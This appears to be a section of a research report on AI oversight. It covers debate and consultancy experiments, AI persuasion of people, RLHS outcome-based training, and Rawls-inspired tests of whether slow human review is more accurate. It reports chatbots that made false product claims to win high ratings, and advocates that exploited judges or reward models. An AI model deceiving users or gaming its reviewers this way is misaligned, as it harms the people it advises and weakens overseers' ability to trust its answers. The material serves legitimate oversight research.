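A simpler experiment from August 2026 tested whether an opponent helps the judge find the truth or only limits the damage an advocate can do. It updated a test from the 2018 paper that proposed debate. The judge was a small image classifier that could see only four of an image's 36 squares. The advocate saw the whole image, made a claim about what it showed and chose squares to support that claim. In debate, an opponent chose some of the squares. The advocates searched directly for the squares that would help them most, and the researcher could vary how hard they searched.

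The judge had first learned to classify images from random squares. As the lone advocate searched harder, the accuracy of its chosen answers fell by 3.1 to 22.8 points across six sets of images. With an opponent, accuracy stayed about the same. But debate was never more than 2.9 points more accurate than pooling the judge's guesses over many random sets of squares, with no strategic advocate. The opponent mostly stopped the advocate from exploiting the judge and added little further insight.

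When the judge instead trained on the squares that advocates chose, consultancy, which uses a single advocate, did about as well as debate. A judge who knows how an advocate selects evidence can allow for that selection. On handwritten digits, a judge that saw only the squares reached 95.8% accuracy with consultancy and 92.3% with a two-turn debate.

Pooling works well on these images because four random squares often contain a useful clue. Four random sentences from a long story rarely would, so an opponent who can find the right passage should help the judge more there. The advocates also couldn't argue, and the judge was neither a person nor a language model. Still, the experiment shows that debate can look much better than consultancy merely because the consultant exploits an unprepared judge.

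### How persuasive models already are with people

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how much current AI systems can change people's opinions. Nearly 7,000 people held text conversations with AI systems or human persuaders. In most of the experiments, they rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after the conversation. The researchers prompted the models to persuade with information but did not train them on these participants.

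Elite competitive debaters, who had helped to choose the topics and prepared for about eight hours, shifted opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. AI shifted them 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them didn't significantly improve their results. In a separate experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Those who talked to an AI gave 21 pence more than those who had chatted about something neutral, and those who talked to a professional fundraiser gave about 7 pence more.

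The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

Across 13 groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate also had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly listeners felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

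These conversations don't measure accuracy as a debate experiment does. Policy opinions have no answer key, nobody paid participants to be right, and no opponent challenged the claims. Hackenburg and colleagues show that the conversations were strongly persuasive, and they found signs that people are poor at spotting false claims as they read.

The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, which leaves about 23 seconds for each of 37 claims, even if the reader does nothing but check them. Extra time gives a reviewer longer to check each claim if the set of claims is fixed, but it may not if the advocate can use that time to write more. Many debate experiments have word limits, which reduce the advantage an advocate could gain by writing more.

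Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, rapid messages may have left people less chance to think of objections. Opinions formed with little thought tend to fade sooner, so if this explained the AI's effect, that effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders' effect. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect had fallen proportionally more, from 7.3 to 0.4. This doesn't support the idea that the AI succeeded only because people weren't thinking, although both remaining effects are small.

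### Training against slow human reviewers

Only the experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effect on people. The results on selection and debate training all come from model judges. None of these experiments trained an advocate against human reviewers who worked slowly and could consult the source, so they don't show how long such reviewers would resist the advocate.

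Reviewers' time is an obvious obstacle. Wen and colleagues used 8,525 verdicts to train a model to imitate unhurried judges. At 20 minutes each, that many slow reviews would take more than 2,800 hours. A developer would probably collect fewer, fit a reward model to them and train the advocate against that model. The advocate could then exploit the reward model's mistakes as well as the reviewers'.

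Experimenters could test this directly by training two copies of a model on the same questions, one with quick verdicts and the other with slow ones. New slow reviewers with access to the source would then judge both copies at several points in training, and the experimenters would compare their verdicts with an answer key. If the reviewers accepted more false answers from the copy trained on slow verdicts, that copy would have learned to get past careful review. Testing at several points matters because accuracy may rise before it falls, as in the invented example with drafts.

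## When slow review is a better judge and when it is only a different one

With an answer key, anyone can check whether slow reviewers are more accurate than quick ones. But developers most need reviewers for questions that have no key, where they must decide how far to trust a slow verdict. Some people treat that verdict as the best standard available, while others think it's another fallible reading of the same material, with its own biases.

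### The case for considered judgment

Irving and Askell expect people's direct answers to reflect mostly fast, intuitive thinking, whereas developers want intuition combined with slow reasoning. People may also lack the knowledge to answer, or the ability to work out the answer quickly. For example, deciding whether malpractice caused an injury may take detailed knowledge of both medicine and law. Irving and Askell think such questions still have a right answer, and a longer, better-informed review seems to bring people closer to it.

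For questions of value, the philosopher John Rawls described what such a review would need. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), he set out which moral judgments to use as evidence about what is just. He called them considered judgments, and they meet roughly these conditions:

- The judge has nothing to gain or fear from deciding either way.
- The case is a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one that people have had a chance to think about.
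- The judge has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair opportunity to state their side.
- The judge feels certain.
- Competent judges at other times and places decide similar cases the same way.
- The judge does not reach the verdict by deliberately applying an ethical principle, because Rawls wants to use these verdicts to test principles.

Rawls does not require any particular amount of time, but time helps because it lets the judge look into the facts and hear from everyone. An hour spent with a single advocate fails the third condition, while a short review of a familiar matter could meet it if the judge has heard both sides.

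Rawls also defines competent judges by traits such as knowledge of the facts and willingness to reconsider, not by the verdicts they give. Otherwise the argument would be circular. A developer who picks slow reviewers because they gave the expected answers can't then use their verdicts to confirm those answers.

### The case for doubting it

Rawls later made considered judgments the starting point of reflective equilibrium, a method in which a person adjusts principles and judgments until they agree. (Irving and Askell use the term for the answer a person would give with unlimited knowledge and time.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* entry recounts the philosopher Richard Brandt's objection that believing something at the outset is no reason to think it credible, so fitting a person's beliefs together may only produce a coherent fiction.

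The entry also cites an experiment by Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in which the order and framing of cases affected professional philosophers' judgments. Neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effect. Rawls accepted that the course of someone's reflection might affect what they conclude.

*The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* adds that Rawls's conditions are rather undemanding. They remove judgments based on bad information, faulty deduction or self-interest, but often leave many that contradict one another.

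Defenders reply that reflection can take known biases into account. A reviewer who learns that order matters can go through the cases again in a different order. But a model trained to win approval may exploit a bias that nobody has noticed.

Considered judgment may be the best standard available and still often be wrong. Irving and Askell quote the economist Robert Sugden's warning against picturing a person as a perfectly rational being inside an error-prone psychological shell. If no such being exists, removing people's limitations one at a time might not bring them closer to a single right answer.

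### What a flawed standard does to the score

Suppose that quick raters are wrong on a share q of two-answer questions and slow reviewers on a share s, and that both are wrong on a share b. When both are wrong they give the same answer, so they disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong:

disagreement = q + s − 2b.

The table uses q = 20% and s = 10%.

| How the errors overlap | Both wrong | Only quick raters wrong | Only slow reviewers wrong | Disagreement |
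|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every slow error is also a quick error | 10% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Errors are independent | 2% | 18% | 8% | 26% |
| No errors in common | 0% | 20% | 10% | 30% |

A developer who treats the slow verdicts as correct would estimate the quick raters' error rate at 10%, 26% or 30%, although the true rate is 20% in every case.

The 10% figure is the most worrying, because a persuasive AI answer that misleads both groups produces this kind of shared error. A perfect rater would also disagree with these slow reviewers 10% of the time, so the score can't distinguish that rater from one who is wrong on a fifth of the questions. It can even rank raters in the wrong order. Raters who err on 12% of questions, independently of the slow reviewers, would disagree with them 19.6% of the time and appear about twice as bad as the rater who is wrong on a fifth.

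If the errors are independent, the developer can correct the measured rate:

q = (disagreement − s) / (1 − 2s).

With the figures above, the estimate is (0.26 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.20. But to calculate it, the developer has to know how often the slow reviewers are wrong. The formula also assumes that the two groups make errors independently, which is unlikely when both have read the same AI answer.

Finding out which group is more accurate is easier. The difference between their error rates equals the share of questions where only the quick raters are wrong minus the share where only the slow reviewers are wrong. This difference is ten points in every row of the table. Specialists therefore need to settle only the questions where the groups disagree. To find errors that both groups share, they would also have to check a sample of the questions where the groups agree.

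With more than two possible answers, both groups can be wrong and still disagree, so the formula no longer holds.

### When slow reviewers agree with one another

Reviewers are reliable if they consistently reach the same verdicts, and accurate if those verdicts are true. If three slow reviewers are each wrong on 10% of two-answer questions and their errors are independent, all three agree on 73% of the questions, and only about one in 700 of these unanimous verdicts is wrong. If their errors all come from persuasive arguments that mislead every reviewer, they agree on every question and are wrong on 10% of them.

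Rawls requires stable verdicts because it seems unreasonable to be confident in a judgment when competent people disagree about it. That is a reason to distrust disputed verdicts, but it doesn't show that undisputed ones are right. For example, if two reviewers disagree on 18% of questions with two possible answers, one of them must be wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 9%. But high agreement doesn't show that the error rate is low, since reviewers who always agree could be wrong every time.

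Agreement among reviewers is stronger evidence when they are likely to make different mistakes. A developer could give one reviewer only the source material, another the AI's argument, and a third the best case against it. If all three reach the same verdict, the AI's argument can't be the only reason, though they may have started with the same misconception.

### Telling better from different

Irving and Askell want ways to identify good judges that don't depend on an independent source of truth, but they add that researchers will still need such a source to check whether those methods work. Several tests can help, and some don't need an answer key.

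The most direct test is to mix questions with known answers into the reviewers' ordinary work. This can take many questions. With 100 questions and the independent errors in the table above, only the slow reviewers would be right on about 18 and only the quick raters on about 8, a gap that could still be due to chance (p is about 0.08). A clear result shows which group is more accurate on questions of this kind. But questions with known answers are often easier to check, and Irving and Askell treat it as an open question whether skill at judging carries over to other subjects.

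Without an answer key, a developer can still measure pull, the rate at which reviewers choose the answer argued to them, by having the same advocate argue each answer in turn to different reviewers, as Carro and colleagues did with their consultant. If an extra hour of review raises pull from 60% to 80%, the highest possible accuracy falls from 90% to 70%. Accuracy itself may not change, but the reviewers are relying more on whichever argument they heard. A developer can conclude much less from a pull near 50%, because reviewers who always give the same wrong answer would also produce that result.

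Another useful test is to change something that shouldn't affect the judgment. Irving and Askell cite a field experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers about 5,000 résumés, some under white-sounding names and some under African American-sounding ones. The name alone changed the chance of a reply, so we can tell the employers were making a mistake without knowing which applicants deserved one. A developer could show reviewers the same answer in plain language and in jargon, one of the changes that Liu and colleagues made to their debates. If slow reviewers' judgments change less than quick reviewers' do, slow review has reduced one source of error, though slow reviewers may still misjudge the substance. The employers didn't know they were in an experiment, but reviewers who know they are in one may hide a bias that would affect their normal work.

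If the same people give a verdict before and after the extra time, researchers can use an answer key to count how many switched from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. Comparing separate groups of quick and slow reviewers would show only the net change in accuracy. But asking for an early verdict may influence the later one, as it did in the experiment with news headlines. Without an answer key, researchers can count how many verdicts changed but can't tell whether the changes improved accuracy.

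A developer can also check whether the extra time brought in new evidence. Reviewers who changed their minds could name the passage, record or calculation responsible, and fresh reviewers could then spend two minutes looking at only that item. If most of them reach the new verdict, the item probably changed the first reviewers' minds. If they don't, argument may have worn the first reviewers down, or the item may need background that takes an hour to acquire. People may also be mistaken about what changed their minds, and genuine evidence can mislead if an advocate selected it.

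### Waiting for the consequences

When someone acts on an answer, the results can show whether the advice was good. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, used this idea to train chatbots. They argue that a rating given at the end of a conversation is partly a prediction of how well the advice will work out. A chatbot can get a higher rating by giving better advice or by making the user too optimistic. Once the user knows the outcome, that optimism no longer raises the rating.

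The test used a simulated shop with three products at a time. The chatbot could see a list of each product's features, but users had to ask about them. Each user had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. A decision scored −1 if the user bought a product that didn't meet the requirement and 0 if the user bought nothing. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $2,000 when $1,000 would have been enough scored 0.5.

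During training, a language model stood in for the human raters. It rated some conversations immediately and others after a simulation of what the user would find out about the purchase. The simulated outcome didn't depend on what the chatbot had said about the product, so exaggeration couldn't improve it.

One model trained on immediate ratings received an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average value of users' decisions was −0.71. In one example from this kind of training, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When training used simulated outcomes, the average rating was lower, at 0.41, but the average value of decisions was higher, at 0.18.

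Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with chatbots trained in the two ways. Participants rated the chatbot right after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| Chatbot trained on | First rating (out of 5) | Rating after the outcome | Average value of decisions | Regret rate |
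|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, even though one chatbot led to much worse decisions. Thinking for longer would probably not have helped, because participants could learn about the products only through the chatbot. They needed an independent source of information.

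The human results come from only ten shopping scenarios with pre-written chatbot replies, and people did not provide any of the training feedback. The requirements were unusually clear, and buyers learned at once whether a product met them. Liang and colleagues say that decisions with several stages may need more elaborate simulations. Participants who bought nothing received no new information, so anyone the chatbot had talked out of a good purchase would never have found out.

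Outside a simulated shop, results also depend on luck. A patient may recover after bad advice or get worse after good advice, so a developer would need many cases to judge an adviser by outcomes.

Simulated outcomes may also be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that a chatbot has no incentive to distort a simulation that does not depend on what it says. But it might still learn to steer users towards choices that the simulator wrongly predicts will turn out well. When they replaced the large simulator with the chatbot's own, much smaller model, the average value of decisions fell from 0.18 to 0.12, which was still higher than with immediate ratings.

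### One disputed answer, two minutes and an hour

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a town finished its flood wall before or after a flood in 1998. The true answer is "after", because builders completed the last section in 2000. Some reviewers hear an advocate argue for "after" and an equal number hear the same advocate argue for "before". The table gives invented results for a two-minute review and for three possible outcomes of the hour that follows.

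| Review | Right after hearing the case for "after" | Right after hearing the case for "before" | Average accuracy | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two minutes | 60% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| An hour of the advocate's argument | 80% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| An hour of research that turns up the builders' completion certificate | 85% | 75% | 80% | 55% |
| An hour of research that turns up a mistaken newspaper article | 25% | 15% | 20% | 55% |

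An hour of the advocate's argument only makes reviewers follow the advocate more often. The certificate improves their judgment, including among those who heard the case for the false answer.

Without an answer key, the newspaper article would seem to work just as well. In both cases, 80% of the reviewers agree with one another, the advocate has little influence, and reviewers can point to a document that supports their verdict. Spending an hour with the article has made them more consistent and harder to manipulate, but much less accurate.

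To tell the two cases apart, a developer has to look at the documents and can ask whether each would probably exist if the other answer were true. Builders would be unlikely to sign a certificate in 2000 for a wall they had finished before 1998, but a newspaper might well report in 1997 that a wall was complete when one section was still missing. The developer could also have reviewers use newspapers to date other projects whose completion dates are known. If they often get those dates wrong, their agreement about the flood wall is weak evidence of when it was finished.

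Later outcomes are less useful here, because a question about a past event may not lead to any decision. If the people who gave the two-minute verdicts were the same ones who found the certificate, the rise from 50% to 80% might consist of 35 corrections and 5 new mistakes per 100 reviewers. That would be much better than if most of them had changed their minds, some to the right answer and others to the wrong one.

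For the hour to count as an improvement, accuracy should rise across many such questions, and reviewers should get better at rejecting false answers as well as accepting true ones. The developer should also check whether every reviewer needs the hour. If people who see only the certificate can reach the right answer in two minutes, one person can do the research and show the others the certificate.

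### Questions without a factual answer

Raters also judge whether an answer is kind, fair or responsible, which no proof can settle. Known answers exist only for cases so clear that hardly anyone would dispute them. When a rater changes their mind about any other case, there is no agreed right answer to show whether the change was an improvement.

Some disagreements about values are partly about facts. If one person thinks a medicine is dangerous and another doesn't, they may disagree about whether a chatbot gave a teenager responsible advice about it. A developer can settle the factual question first and then see whether they still disagree.

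Developers can also test for influences that the reviewers would reject. If a panel's verdict changes with the order of two cases, and its members agree that order is irrelevant, they can't defend both verdicts. If longer reflection reduces such changes, the panel's judgment has improved in one respect, though its final verdict may still be wrong.

Rawls's conditions can also help check how the developer runs the review. For example, raters who lose money for disagreeing with slow reviewers have a stake in the verdict, and may try to guess what the slow reviewers will say instead of giving their own opinion.

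The conditions help less with unfamiliar cases. Rawls excludes hypothetical cases and prefers conflicts likely to arise in ordinary life. But developers often need judgments about requests that nobody has made before or that they invented to test a model, and extra time can't fully replace experience with similar cases.

Requiring judges to feel certain is also doubtful. Rawls distinguishes feeling certain of a judgment from having evidence that supports it, but he still excludes judgments the judge doesn't feel sure of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a person with far-right commitments who is weakly drawn to equality and liberty. Discarding that person's uncertain judgments would remove the ones that reflection might have strengthened. Long discussions can also raise confidence without improving judgment, as Carro and colleagues' group chats did on factual questions.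 If that happens, a developer who keeps only confident verdicts will keep more of them after long discussions, even though the judges' judgment hasn't improved.

In Rawls's later method, even a considered judgment is only a starting point, which a person may revise if it conflicts with a well-supported principle. A slow verdict about values is therefore only evidence to weigh against other judgments and arguments.

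Reviewers may also keep disagreeing. Rawls imagines a case in which a third of competent judges decide one way, a third decide the other way and the rest don't know. He counts none of these as considered judgments. Irving and Askell expect some disagreements to remain even after unlimited reflection. They want an AI system to recognise these cases and either choose an action that is reasonable whichever side is right or leave the matter for people to discuss further. A majority vote would hide the disagreement that the system needs to learn about.

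The right answer may also differ between communities. Irving and Askell give the example of a trust game, in which one player hands money to another, who decides how much to return. The correct response may be to return at least half in one community and something else in another. They suggest asking people who have played the game how much the second player should return, rather than how much most players do return, since the answers could differ. A slow panel drawn from one community could answer consistently and still be a poor guide to what people elsewhere consider fair.
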